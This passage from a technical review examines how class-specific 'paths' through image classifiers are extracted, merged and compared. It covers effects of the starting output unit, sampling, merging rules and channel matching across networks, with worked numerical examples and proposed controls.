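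Khakzar and colleagues also examined what the paths contain by restricting the network to 2% of its neurons and generating an image that made the restricted network respond as strongly as possible. For a photograph of figs, the contribution rankings produced an image of figs. The deliberately misleading algorithm and DGR with random starting values produced images that looked like noise, but DGR with gates starting at 1 did not. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye with both contribution rankings and to feathers with DGR starting at 1. These examples agree with the Jaccard comparison, though they cover only a few images.

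Contribution rankings are not a neutral standard for judging DGR, because they rest on the debatable assumption that inactive neurons are irrelevant. They give every inactive neuron a score of zero, so by definition they avoid selecting inactive neurons. Suppose a neuron detects antlers and greatly lowers the cat score whenever it is active. It is inactive on a cat picture, and one could argue that the absence of antlers is part of why the network answers "cat". But removing the neuron changes nothing, because its value is already zero, so its contribution score is zero. Khakzar and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a value of zero means the neuron's feature is missing from the image.

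Khakzar and colleagues also offer evidence that does not rely on this definition. They used the contribution paths to find the most important pixels in each image, removed those pixels and retrained the network on the altered images. Accuracy should fall if the pixels matter. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574 for paths from integrated gradients and 0.741 for integrated gradients applied directly to the pixels. Lower is better, so this supports the contribution paths. They did not run the test on DGR's paths, because they considered paths from the pruning objective unsuitable for finding important pixels. But since they accept that DGR with gates starting at 1 finds roughly the right neurons, its paths would have been worth testing too.

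## Does starting from the predicted class build in class differences?

The effective path starts at the output unit of the predicted class, so the traces of a cat picture and an airliner picture begin at different units. Each output unit has its own weights on the last hidden layer, so two traces can select different units there even if the layer's values are identical. Some of the reported difference between class paths may therefore come from the starting point rather than from how the network processes the images.

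Suppose the last hidden layer has four units with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. The cat unit's weights on them are 2, 0, 1 and 0, so it receives contributions of 8, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to 10. The dog unit's weights are 0, 2, 1 and 1, so it receives 0, 6, 2 and 1, which add up to 9. With a coverage threshold θ of 0.5, a trace from the cat unit keeps only unit 1 and a trace from the dog unit keeps only unit 2. The two paths share no units in this layer, although both come from the same image.

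In practice, the method would trace back only from the cat unit, because "cat" has the higher value. But a slight change to the image can make "dog" higher. If unit 2 rises from 3 to 3.6, the dog unit rises to 10.2, the prediction becomes "dog", and the path in this layer changes from {1} to {2}.

When a path consists of connections, as in Qiu and colleagues' comparison of digits in LeNet, the paths of two classes can't overlap in the last layer, because each connection there leads to only one class's output unit. This difference is real, since the output weights are part of the network. But a network with random weights has it too, so it isn't evidence that training has given each class its own route through the earlier layers.

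Contribution ranking and layer-wise relevance propagation also start from the output for one class. Distillation Guided Routing (DGR) keeps the channels that preserve the prediction, so it too favours channels that support the predicted class, even though it doesn't trace backwards.

### How far down does the starting unit matter?

The influence of the starting unit may fade within a few layers. In the example, suppose units 1 and 2 both receive input from units p and q in the layer below. Unit 1 receives 3 from p and 1 from q, and unit 2 receives 2 from p and 1 from q. With θ = 0.5, both traces keep only p, and from there down they are identical. If unit 2 had received most of its input from q, the traces would have differed for at least one more layer.

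Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) ran the closest published test of this in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They applied layer-wise relevance propagation to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, starting from different classes for the same ImageNet photograph: the three top-ranked classes and ten drawn at random from the top hundred. Each run produced a saliency map, which marks how much each pixel mattered. The maps for a given photograph were almost identical, whichever class the run started from.

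Gu and colleagues attribute this to which units the image activates. Inactive units can't receive relevance, and a pooling layer that forwards only the largest value in each region passes relevance back only to that value's position. They conclude that the same units receive relevance for every starting class, though in slightly different amounts, because both restrictions depend only on the image. This can't be exactly true in the last hidden layer, where their rule passes relevance only through positive weights, and which weights are positive depends on the class. But one or two layers further down, almost every active unit has a positive connection to some unit that already has relevance.

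*When Explanations Lie* (2019), a study of backward methods, gives a mathematical reason for the fading. It treats each backward step as multiplication by a matrix. If no entry of these matrices is negative, a long product of them approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same result. For example, suppose a step sends 70% of unit 1's relevance to a lower unit p and 30% to q, and sends 40% of unit 2's relevance to p and 60% to q. Starting with all the relevance on unit 1 gives p a share of 0.70, and starting on unit 2 gives it 0.40. If the same proportions apply at every step, the shares after three steps are 0.583 and 0.556. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all the modified backward methods tested except DeepLIFT converged in this way.

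*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), a second comparison of backward methods, likewise found that three of them produced very similar maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat". The choice of starting class can therefore have little effect on the pixel map, even when the classes are as different as a dog and a cat.

These results suggest that the starting unit matters mainly near the output, but they concern maps, not paths. A map shows relevance scores, while an effective path keeps only the smallest set of inputs that reaches the threshold. Small differences in the scores can change which inputs are kept, so two traces may select different units in a layer where their scores are nearly the same.

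Xie and colleagues choose paths by ranking neurons by relevance, so their method could have the same problem. At α = 1 it keeps every neuron with positive relevance, regardless of the amount. Images of the same class still had more similar paths than images of different classes, by 0.18 to 0.25 in three of the five networks. If the set of neurons with positive relevance hardly depends on the starting class, most of that gap must come from the images. That condition holds only for rules that pass on positive contributions alone, like the one Gu and colleagues used. Under rules that also produce negative relevance, a neuron could have positive relevance for "cat" and negative relevance for "dog".

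### Does the useful information lie near the output?

Detectors of adversarial images get most of the information they need from the top layers of the network. For nearly all attacks on AlexNet, Qiu and colleagues needed three layers, the fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Gan and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off in their own version of backward tracing. Tracing all eight AlexNet layers took about ten times as long as tracing three and gave virtually the same accuracy.

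We would expect this if the starting unit created the class differences, because its influence is greatest near the output. We would also expect it if the images created them, because high layers respond to whole objects and low layers respond to edges. ResNet-50 is slightly more informative. It has only one fully connected layer, and accuracy in that network levelled off within ten layers. If the layers before the last one added to that accuracy, then the convolutional layers also differed between classes, even though only the last layer has separate weights for each class.

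### What the starting unit can't explain

The trace starts at the output unit for 3 both for a genuine 3 and for an adversarial image that the network classifies as a 3. The lower containment that Qiu and colleagues found for adversarial images must therefore come from the images.

Their second trace supports this, since adversarial images in AlexNet fit the path of their runner-up class better than normal images do. The runner-up for an adversarial image is probably often the class the picture really shows. If so, a trace from the "cat" unit fits the cat path better when the picture contains a cat, so the starting unit alone doesn't determine the path.

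Qiu and colleagues traced paths for one image from two starting points, the network's two best guesses at its class, but they compare each path only with its own class path. Comparing the two paths with each other would have directly tested how much a path changes when only the starting unit does. The effect might be smaller than for a cat and an airliner, though, because a network's two best guesses tend to resemble each other.

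Gan and colleagues' forward version has no starting unit, because it selects neurons by their values alone. On AlexNet, its detection score was 0.03 below that of Qiu and colleagues' effective-path detector and 0.06 above that of a detector based on DGR. On ResNet-18, no forward or backward version scored more than 0.01 below the effective-path detector.

Gan and colleagues attribute the forward version's loss of 0.03 to its not tracing backwards. However, that version also replaces the coverage threshold with a fixed cut-off, so it differs in two ways. A fairer comparison is with their backward version that also uses fixed cut-offs. On AlexNet, that backward version scored 0 to 0.02 above the effective-path detector, so the forward version scored 0.03 to 0.05 below the backward one. The detector therefore keeps most of its accuracy without starting from a class.

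This is the best evidence that class paths don't merely reflect where the trace begins, but it is indirect. The detector checks whether an image fits the path of its predicted class, and an adversarial image might fit badly because its activations are unusual for any class. Gan and colleagues don't report how similar the forward paths of different classes are, so we don't know whether they are more alike than the backward paths.

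### Class paths in an untrained network

An untrained network has output units for every class but has learned nothing about the classes. Any difference between its class paths must therefore come from the starting units, the images or sampling.

Qiu and colleagues' measurements of a ResNet during training come close to this control, because they start from its random initial weights. The similarity between class paths rose at first, so the paths must have been less alike in the untrained network than slightly later in training. Measured by connections, the similarity didn't fall back when the paths later became sparser. Low similarity between classes therefore doesn't prove learned specialization, because the similarity was lower with random weights than after some training. The later fall in similarity measured by weights is a better sign of learning, but only if it goes below the value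 at the random start.

The density of the class paths stayed the same while their similarity rose, which suggests that the low initial similarity was not caused by merging too few images. An untrained network classifies few images correctly, so if Qiu and colleagues merged only correctly classified images here, as they do elsewhere, some of the first class paths would come from a handful of images and might overlap little as a result. But those paths would also be small, and their density would rise as accuracy improved.

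The early rise is surprising because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that neurons favouring particular classes emerge in all layers during the first epochs, or passes through the training data. The paper's explanation is that a network with random weights is close to linear, so its early and late layers represent images similarly and late layers can use crude class features from early ones. This similarity was indeed high in the first few epochs and then dropped. More class-selective neurons should make class paths less alike, yet Qiu and colleagues saw the opposite. Both findings can be true, because a neuron that responds most strongly to cats may still be among the largest contributors to "dog". The two studies may also have looked at different periods of training.

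Similar pictures can also have similar paths without any training. Two handwritten 1s cover nearly the same pixels, so random filters respond to them similarly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) shows the equivalent effect in language models. It searched for interpretable features in three trained models and in copies with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the untrained copies scored 0.60 to 0.68. The study attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between inputs that survive random processing. For image paths, the equivalent baseline would be the same-class and different-class similarities in an untrained network, measured at the same density as in the trained one.

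Comparing a path with random sets of units is no substitute for running the same method on an untrained network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested 75 circuits in language models, and each preserved the model's performance better than 100 random sub-networks with the same number of connections. This shows that the circuits matter in the trained model, but not how much structure the method would find in an untrained one.

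### Randomizing the weights

Researchers often test saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They randomized the layers one after another, from the last to the first, and compared the new map with the original after each step. The maps they derived from contribution paths changed clearly, so the maps passed the test. Some other methods fail, including one form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

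The test doesn't show whether the paths themselves change. Khakzar and colleagues compute their maps from the gradient through the neurons on the path. That gradient depends on the weights, so randomizing them would change the map even if the same neurons stayed on the path. Nobody seems to have published a version of the test for convolutional networks that compares the neurons on the path before and after randomization.

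Randomizing only the last layer would be especially useful here because it leaves every value in the hidden layers unchanged. The predictions would become arbitrary, so each trace would have to start from the unit for the image's true class. If class paths remained as distinct as before, their separation would not depend on the learned output weights. It could still come from the images or from starting the traces at different units.

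### Tracing from the wrong class

Separating the effect of the image from that of the starting unit requires tracing some images from the unit of a class they don't belong to. The table uses a cat photograph as an example and compares its path, traced from the cat unit, with four others. The similarities are Xie and colleagues' averages over all classes for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, at α = 0.9.

| Second photograph | Second trace starts from | What differs besides the photograph | Similarity |
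|---|---|---|---|
| another cat | cat unit | nothing | 0.67 |
| another cat | dog unit | starting unit | not measured |
| a dog | cat unit | class of the image | not measured |
| a dog | dog unit | both | 0.32 |

The published gap of 0.35 is the difference between the top and bottom rows. If two cats traced from different units scored 0.35, while a cat and a dog traced from the same unit scored 0.65, nearly the whole gap would be due to the starting unit. If those scores were reversed, nearly the whole gap would be due to the images. Both middle rows might also come out near 0.35, which would mean that changing either the starting unit or the class of the image is enough to separate the paths. Each comparison uses two different photographs, because tracing the same photograph twice would hold all the activations fixed, which by itself would raise the similarity.

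Tracing from the wrong class can be difficult because the dog unit, for example, may have a negative value on a cat picture, which leaves no positive total for the kept inputs to cover. Gu and colleagues avoided this by choosing their random classes from the top hundred, where the values were positive. With paths, the same restriction would favour classes that resemble the true one and probably understate the effect of the starting unit. One could instead require the kept inputs to cover a share θ of the positive contributions, for both right and wrong classes.

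When maps look alike, Gu and colleagues subtract a second map, which represents all the other classes, and keep only what is left. This brings out the pixels that distinguish, for example, a zebra from everything else. The method would be a poor choice for comparing paths between classes, because it would remove the units that classes share before anyone had counted them.

The results should be reported separately for each layer, since the starting unit may dominate the last hidden layer and have no effect five layers below. Forward paths would be another check, because they have no starting unit to vary. Gan and colleagues have released their code, trained models and class paths, so measuring how much forward paths overlap within and between classes would require no new training.

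## Does merging many images create or hide class differences?

Merging can create or hide class differences, depending on the merging rule and the number of images. The same image paths can give two classes clearly distinct class paths under one rule and identical ones under another.

### Three rules for combining image paths

Qiu et al. and Gan et al. take the union across images, so the class path includes every unit that is critical in at least one correctly classified training image. Lin et al. keep only the neurons that are critical in more than a set share, such as 70%, of a sample of the class's images.

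A third option is to average the gates from Distillation Guided Routing (DGR) over a class and keep the channels whose mean exceeds a cut-off. Qiu and colleagues object that gates do not merge directly, because they are continuous numbers and the full record for a class grows with every image. Averaging avoids that growth, but the mean does not distinguish how often a channel is critical from how far its gate opens. If a channel's gate is 1 on 60% of cat pictures, 6 on 10% of dog pictures and 0 on all the others, its mean is 0.6 for both classes.

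With a cut-off of zero, averaging produces the same class path as a union, since a single open gate makes the mean positive. A higher cut-off gives some protection against the rare images for which DGR returns the whole network, because one such image among 100 adds only 0.01 to each channel's mean.

### Rare units in a union

Take a unit that is critical in a fraction p of a class's images. The probability that it is missing from one randomly chosen image path is 1 − p, and the probability that it is missing from all of n image paths is (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore enters the union with probability

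u = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Two classes can seem to have separate paths after merging even if they use every unit equally often. Among units with the same p, each class path contains a random share u, so the expected Jaccard similarity is about u / (2 − u), the chance formula for two paths of density u. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, u is 0.63 and the similarity is only 0.46.

| Unit is critical in | 10 images per class | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
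|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of images | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% of images | 0.05 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% of images | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

Real class paths contain both common and rare units, so sampling lowers their similarity by less than the smallest values in the table suggest. The reduction is largest when many units are critical in fewer than about one in n images.

Large unions can instead hide class differences. A unit that is critical in half of all cat pictures but only 0.1% of dog pictures is a strong sign of a cat. But with 5,000 pictures per class, it has a 99.3% chance of also entering the dog path, in which case the comparison counts it as shared.

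### Where to set a frequency threshold

A frequency threshold can preserve such differences only if it lies between the two classes' frequencies. For example, two classes, A and B, might use 280 units as follows.

| Number of units | Critical in images of A | Critical in images of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 60% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% |
| 200 | 2% | 2% |

A large union includes all 280 units for both classes, so the Jaccard similarity is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, each class path has 50 units. The two paths share 20 of the 80 units that appear in either one, so the similarity is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, only the 20 common units remain in each path, and the similarity is 1 again.

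In this example, every threshold from 10% to just under 60% gives a similarity of 0.25. Plotting similarity across all thresholds would show this plateau, which might not be visible from a single threshold.

Sampling error affects thresholds too, but mainly for units close to the threshold. If a unit is critical in 52% of a class's images, a sample of 100 images will put it at or below 50% more than a third of the time. A unit at 90% or 2% will almost certainly fall on the correct side.

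This may explain a result that Lin and colleagues call counterintuitive. Class paths built from fewer images preserved the classifier's confidence about as well as those built from more. They suggest that the most class-relevant neurons are equally relevant for one image or many. But even a tenth of a CIFAR-10 test class is 100 images, enough to estimate a share of 70% with a standard error under five percentage points. Most neurons would therefore stay on the same side of the threshold.

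### When a class has several routes

A threshold can also create a class difference when the classes differ only in their mix of photographs. Suppose a network uses channels 1 to 10 for close-ups and channels 11 to 20 for full-body shots, for both cats and dogs. If 60% of the cat pictures are close-ups and 60% of the dog pictures are full-body shots, a threshold of 0.5 gives cats the path {1, …, 10} and dogs the path {11, …, 20}. The two paths share no channels, although the network processes cats and dogs the same way. A union would correctly give both classes the same 20 channels.

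The remedy is to compare close-ups with close-ups and full-body shots with full-body shots. Evidence from language models supports this. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for a grammar task fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that averaging over mixed templates does not find the one circuit for the task, because the model has several.

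The analogy has limits, since sentence templates divide examples more sharply than camera angles do. But Xie and colleagues found clusters of image paths within single classes, which suggests that the same problem can occur in image classifiers.

### Do 100 images fill a class path?

Gan and colleagues report that a class path "starts to saturate around 100 images" and that adding more images does not make it cover the whole network. If a path were 95% complete after 100 images, two paths for the same class, each built from a different 100 images, would have an expected similarity of about 0.90. Sampling could then explain only a small part of why Gan and colleagues found a similarity of 0.36, rather than 1, between ImageNet classes in AlexNet.

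However, a path can look saturated while it is still growing. Suppose a class has 5,000 units that are critical in many images and another 5,000 that are each critical in only 0.1% of images. After 100 images, the union contains about 5,480 units, and the next image adds four or five, less than 0.1% of the total, so a graph of the union's size would look flat. Yet after 1,000 images, the union has about 8,160 units, roughly 50% more.

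Class paths can keep growing long after 100 images, but Qiu and colleagues' results show that they stay within a limited part of the network. With θ = 0.5, the merged path of all training images contained 20.5% of the connections in AlexNet, 17.2% in VGG-16, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so a connection that is critical in one of every 100,000 would almost certainly be included. Nearly 80% of AlexNet's connections must therefore be critical less often than that, or never.

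### Why CIFAR-10 classes might overlap more

The number of images combined in each class path may help explain why Gan and colleagues found much more overlap in CIFAR-10 (0.61) than in ImageNet (0.36). CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and ImageNet has about 1,300, but the class paths include only correctly classified images. Gan and colleagues' ResNet-18 is 94.49% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their AlexNet is 55.13% accurate on ImageNet. If accuracy is similar on the training images, each class path combines about 4,700 images in CIFAR-10 and 700 in ImageNet.

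The effect could be large. Two identical classes with the 5,000 common and 5,000 rare units described above would have an expected similarity of 0.71 with 700 images per class and 0.99 with 4,700. This difference of 0.28 is slightly larger than the gap of 0.25 between the two datasets. The example only shows what is possible, because the actual number of rare units is unknown.

The ImageNet score of 0.36 itself is harder to explain by sampling. If every unit were critical in 0.11% of each class's images, merging 700 images per class would produce a similarity of about 0.37. But only a tenth of the units would be in the path after 100 images, and the path would still be growing almost in proportion to the number of images, which contradicts the reported saturation. Sampling may therefore contribute to the low score, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

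Using only correctly classified images ensures that every trace for the cat path starts at the cat unit, but it also removes the cats that the network mistakes for dogs. Those images probably use more of the units that dogs use, so leaving them out should make the classes look more distinct. The rule removes nearly half the ImageNet images for AlexNet, if its accuracy on training images is similar, but only about one in twenty CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18. This difference could also lower the overlap for ImageNet relative to CIFAR-10.

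### Comparing two halves of one class

A split-half control measures how much two class paths differ when only the images change. For cats and dogs, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the cat images and divide them into two equal halves.
2. Build a class path from each half, using the same extraction method, settings and merging rule.
3. Calculate the similarity of the two cat paths.
4. Build a dog path from the same number of dog images and compare it with each of the cat paths.
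5. Repeat all steps with new random halves and average the results.

Suppose we split the cat images into two halves and merge the routing paths of the images in each half. If the two merged cat paths are much more similar to each other than to a merged dog path, the difference between cats and dogs exceeds sampling error. All three merged paths must come from the same number of images, because half a class gives a smaller union than the full class. For the same reason, we can't compare the similarity between the two halves with a published score for full classes.

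The 280-unit example shows what this control would find under different rules. The values are expected similarities.

| Merging rule | Two samples of class A | Class A and class B |
|---|---|---|
| Union of 3 images | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Union of 20 images | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Union of 100 images | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Union of 1,000 images | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Critical in more than 50% of 100 images | 0.97 | 0.26 |
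| Critical in more than 80% of 100 images | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The union of 20 images is the most misleading case. Its similarity is 0.50 both between classes and within the same class, so the between-class value is not evidence of class-specificity. The classes do differ, but over 90% of the mismatched units are among the 200 rare ones that both classes use equally often. The union of three images still shows part of the real difference, because a unit that is critical in 10% of images is likely to be missing from it.

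*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* made a similar comparison in language models. It extracted circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The sequences were drawn from four groups of words, ranging from uncommon to very common, and a control group of mixed frequency. For each group, the study drew three new sets of sequences and extracted a circuit from each set.

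| Model | Same word group | Different word groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, the circuits for common and uncommon words have a similarity of only 0.366, but two circuits for the same word group are hardly more alike, so the low score is little evidence that the groups have largely separate circuits. Word frequency does have a small effect, which is statistically significant in all five models. Only 1–2% of the connections that appeared to belong to a single word group turned up in all three of its circuits, compared with 57–82% of the connections common to all groups.

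We can't predict from these results what we would find for image classes. The task is the same for every word group, but a network must give different answers for cats and dogs, so a larger gap between classes would be unsurprising.

### Shuffling the labels

Label shuffling tests whether the true classes produce more distinct paths than random groups of the same images. For example, given the stored paths of 500 cat images and 500 dog images, we randomly split all 1,000 into two groups of 500, merge each group by the usual rule and calculate the similarity between the two merged paths. Repeating this 999 times shows how similar two class paths would be if the labels were irrelevant. If the true cat and dog paths are less similar than all 999 shuffled pairs, the probability of such a result by chance is about one in 1,000.

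The shuffle test requires no new extraction, because the image paths stay the same. In the 280-unit example, a shuffled group contains equal numbers of images from A and B on average, so the 60 units that distinguish the classes are each critical in about 35% of its images. A 50% threshold removes these units, and the shuffled paths have a similarity of nearly 1, compared with 0.26 for the true classes. With unions of 100 images, the true and shuffled pairs both score 0.83, so the test can't detect the class difference, which the merging rule has already removed.

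A positive result may still come partly from the unit where the trace starts, because a cat picture in a shuffled group keeps the path traced from the cat unit. Testing each layer separately would help to check this. The size of the gap also matters, because a statistically significant gap can be tiny, as in the Pythia models.

### Making the classes equal in size

Classes that are hard to recognise contribute fewer correctly classified images, and this alone can change how much their units overlap with those of other classes. Suppose two classes have 1,300 images each, and the network correctly classifies 1,170 of one and 260 of the other. For units that are critical in 0.1% of each class's images, the two unions have an expected similarity of 0.21. If each class contributed 715 images, keeping the total the same, the expected similarity would be 0.34.

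To prevent this, we can count the correctly classified images in every class, take the smallest count, and draw that many at random from each class. We can repeat the draw several times and average the results so that they don't depend on one selection. The same method could test whether the number of images explains CIFAR-10's higher overlap. If its classes still had a similarity of 0.61 with 700 images each, the number of images would not be the reason. The network and the type of picture would still differ in this comparison, but repeating the measurement on CIFAR-10 alone with 100, 300, 700 and 4,000 images per class would isolate the effect of the number of images.

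Merging equal numbers of images can still produce paths of different sizes, as the handwritten 1s suggest. A second control therefore ranks each class's units by how often they are critical and keeps the same number of top-ranked units per class, such as 1,000. To reach that number, a less varied class may have to include units that are rarely critical, so it is worth reporting the results both with and without this adjustment.

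### Class paths as statistical estimates

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit extracted from a language model as an estimate with a margin of error. Using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (randomly drawing examples from the original dataset, with repeats allowed) and extracted a circuit from each. The average Jaccard similarity between circuits was 0.561, below the 0.8 they tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In one task, changing only the merging rule, from the sum of the scores to their median, reduced the similarity to a reference circuit from 0.571 to 0.086, although these circuits had only 16 and 10 connections. Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits from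 four samples of 1,000 prompts, their own scoring method produced overlaps at least as high as those of the standard one.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use resampling to decide which channels belong to a class. They applied this method to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with 100 ImageNet classes and 50 images per class. For each class, they created 1,000 random subsets by deleting each image with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20 images on average. In each subset, they ranked the channels of each layer by a score, such as relevance to the class, and kept a fixed top share. A channel enters the final class path only if they can conclude with high confidence that it would be selected in more than 95% of such subsets.

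This is also a frequency threshold, but it counts subsets instead of images. A channel that is important in only 60% of the images could still have a high average score in nearly every subset and so pass the threshold. With these settings, the procedure guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the selected channels stay selected if someone adds, removes or replaces one image.

For the class "digital watch", the channels that passed the test responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. An ordinary class path would include both kinds. Hands also appear in photographs of other objects, so unstable channels could make two classes look more alike if both their paths include them, or less alike if only one path includes them by chance.

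Anani and colleagues' procedure tests stability but not class-specificity, since a channel that detects edges in every picture could pass the test for all 100 classes. It is also less demanding than a split-half control, because two of its subsets share about eight of their roughly 20 images on average, while the two halves of a class share none. Applying the procedure separately to each half and comparing the results within and between classes would test both properties.

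## Do independently trained networks form the same class paths?

Splitting a class's images in half tests how much the class path depends on the particular images, but not how much it depends on the training run, because both halves go through the same network. A network retrained from new random weights might form an equivalent path for cats or an entirely different one.

The studies of image classifiers described so far compare paths within one trained network, so the evidence across training runs is indirect. It comes from comparisons of individual channels in separately trained networks and of the connections that survive pruning. (Results for Distillation Guided Routing with random starting gates don't help, because those gates vary the extraction and leave the network unchanged.)

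### Why channel 17 has no counterpart called channel 17

A channel's number only gives its position in the layer. Reordering a layer's channels, together with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, because each unit in the next layer sums its inputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 512 channels has 512! possible orders, all equally likely under random initialization. Channel 17 may therefore detect ears in one network and grass in another.

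Suppose we copy a trained network, shuffle the channels in the copy, and extract a cat path containing 10% of the channels from each network. If we compare the paths by channel number, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.05, which is what we would expect by chance for paths of this size. Once we match the channels correctly, the similarity is 1.

The scale of a channel is arbitrary too. In a ReLU network, we can double a channel's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. The effective path stays the same because the contributions to each unit keep their proportions. Gan and colleagues' forward version uses only the activation values, so rescaling can change its path.

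### Matching channels before comparing paths

The most direct comparison pairs the channels first:

1. Show both networks the same images and record how strongly each channel responds.
2. In each layer, correlate every channel of the first network with every channel of the second, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
3. Renumber the second network's channels to follow this pairing.
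4. Extract cat and dog paths from a different set of images, using only those that both networks classify correctly.
5. Compare the first network's cat path with the second network's cat path and with its dog path, layer by layer.

The comparison with the dog path is needed to tell whether the channels shared by the two cat paths are specific to cats. If the two cat paths have a similarity of 0.30, and the first network's cat path has a similarity of 0.29 to the second network's dog path, the networks mostly share channels that serve every class.

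Step 4 matters because networks with equal accuracy can give different answers. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of small networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 pairs, the two networks reached the same accuracy within 10,000 updates but still disagreed on 3.06% of images on average. On those images, at least one network is wrong, and the two traces start from different classes.

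Channels should also be paired using different images from those used to compare the paths, because a search through many candidates finds some agreement by chance. With 512 unrelated channels to choose from, the best correlation would average about 0.3 over 100 images, but only about 0.01 over 50,000. Pairing channels by whether they lie on the cat path would be worse, since any two cat paths of equal size would then agree perfectly.

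### How forced pairing can misstate agreement

One-to-one matching gives every channel a partner, even if it has no real counterpart. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two networks that represent human faces equally well, one with six filters and the other with five. The matching pairs five of the six filters with suitable partners and the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. A path comparison would count that poor match as a difference, although both networks represent the same information.

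We could instead match each channel to the most similar one in the other network, even if that one is already matched. The sixth face filter would then get a suitable match, but the result would depend on which network we start from. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a symmetric score that can divide a channel's match among several others. When both layers have the same number of channels, however, this score equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching, so it doesn't solve the problem. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) allows some units to stay unmatched, because forced matches make the comparison sensitive to noise and outliers. If we used this method for paths, we would have to report how many path channels stayed unmatched, since dropping them without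 comment would make the networks look more alike.

Forced pairing can also overstate agreement. Suppose one network has a channel for cat ears and the other has a channel for cat fur. Each is active on half of the cat pictures, independently of the other, and on no other pictures. If cats make up a tenth of all images, the correlation between the two channels is 0.47 because both respond only to cats. Matching may pair them and count them as a shared part of the cat path. Correlating the channels on cat pictures alone would reveal the mistake, because the correlation there is zero.

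A more general control is to apply the same procedure to two untrained networks. They have no learned detectors, so any agreement between them must come from the images, the architecture and the search for partners. If two trained networks agree no more than the untrained pair does, their matching score is not evidence that they learned the same channels.

### How many channels have a partner?

Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, each with nearly the same architecture as AlexNet but different random starting weights. All four reached an accuracy between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers correlated the channels of different networks over the whole validation set and all image positions, then counted the channels in one network that had no correlation above 0.5 with any channel in another.

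| Convolutional layer | Channels | No partner above 0.5 | Illustrative path overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.19 |

The last column uses these shares to estimate how much matched cat paths would overlap. The estimate assumes that each cat path contains 10% of a layer's channels, that a channel with a partner correlated above 0.5 is on the path exactly when its partner is, and that the other channels have random partners. On these assumptions, the paths would overlap well in the first two layers and hardly more than by chance in the fourth. The real overlap could be higher if partners with a correlation of 0.4 also tend to be on the path together, or lower if a correlation of 0.6 is too weak to ensure this.

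Li and colleagues also tried to predict each channel of one network from a weighted sum of channels in the other, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. A good prediction took about 4.7 channels on average in the first layer and about 2.5 in the second. They conclude that networks learn the same small groups of features but divide them differently among channels. If so, one channel on the first network's cat path may correspond to several on the second's, and comparing groups of channels would be fairer than comparing single ones.

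This method worked poorly in the three higher layers, where the lowest prediction errors were between 0.38 and 0.44, compared with 0.16 in the first layer. With the heaviest penalty, which should push nearly all the weights to zero, the error was about 0.5 in every layer. The higher layers may contain features that only one network has learned, but Li and colleagues don't rule out a fault in how they trained the mapping.

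### Newer networks and two controls

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured one-to-one agreement in four larger networks. They trained two copies of each on ImageNet from different random weights and matched channels using the value at the centre of each channel's map. They then repeated the matching after applying a random rotation to one network's channels, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all the channels in its layer but preserves the overall geometry of the responses.

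| Network | Matched correlation, lowest to highest layer score | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 |
| VGG-16 | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 |
| VGG-19 | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 |

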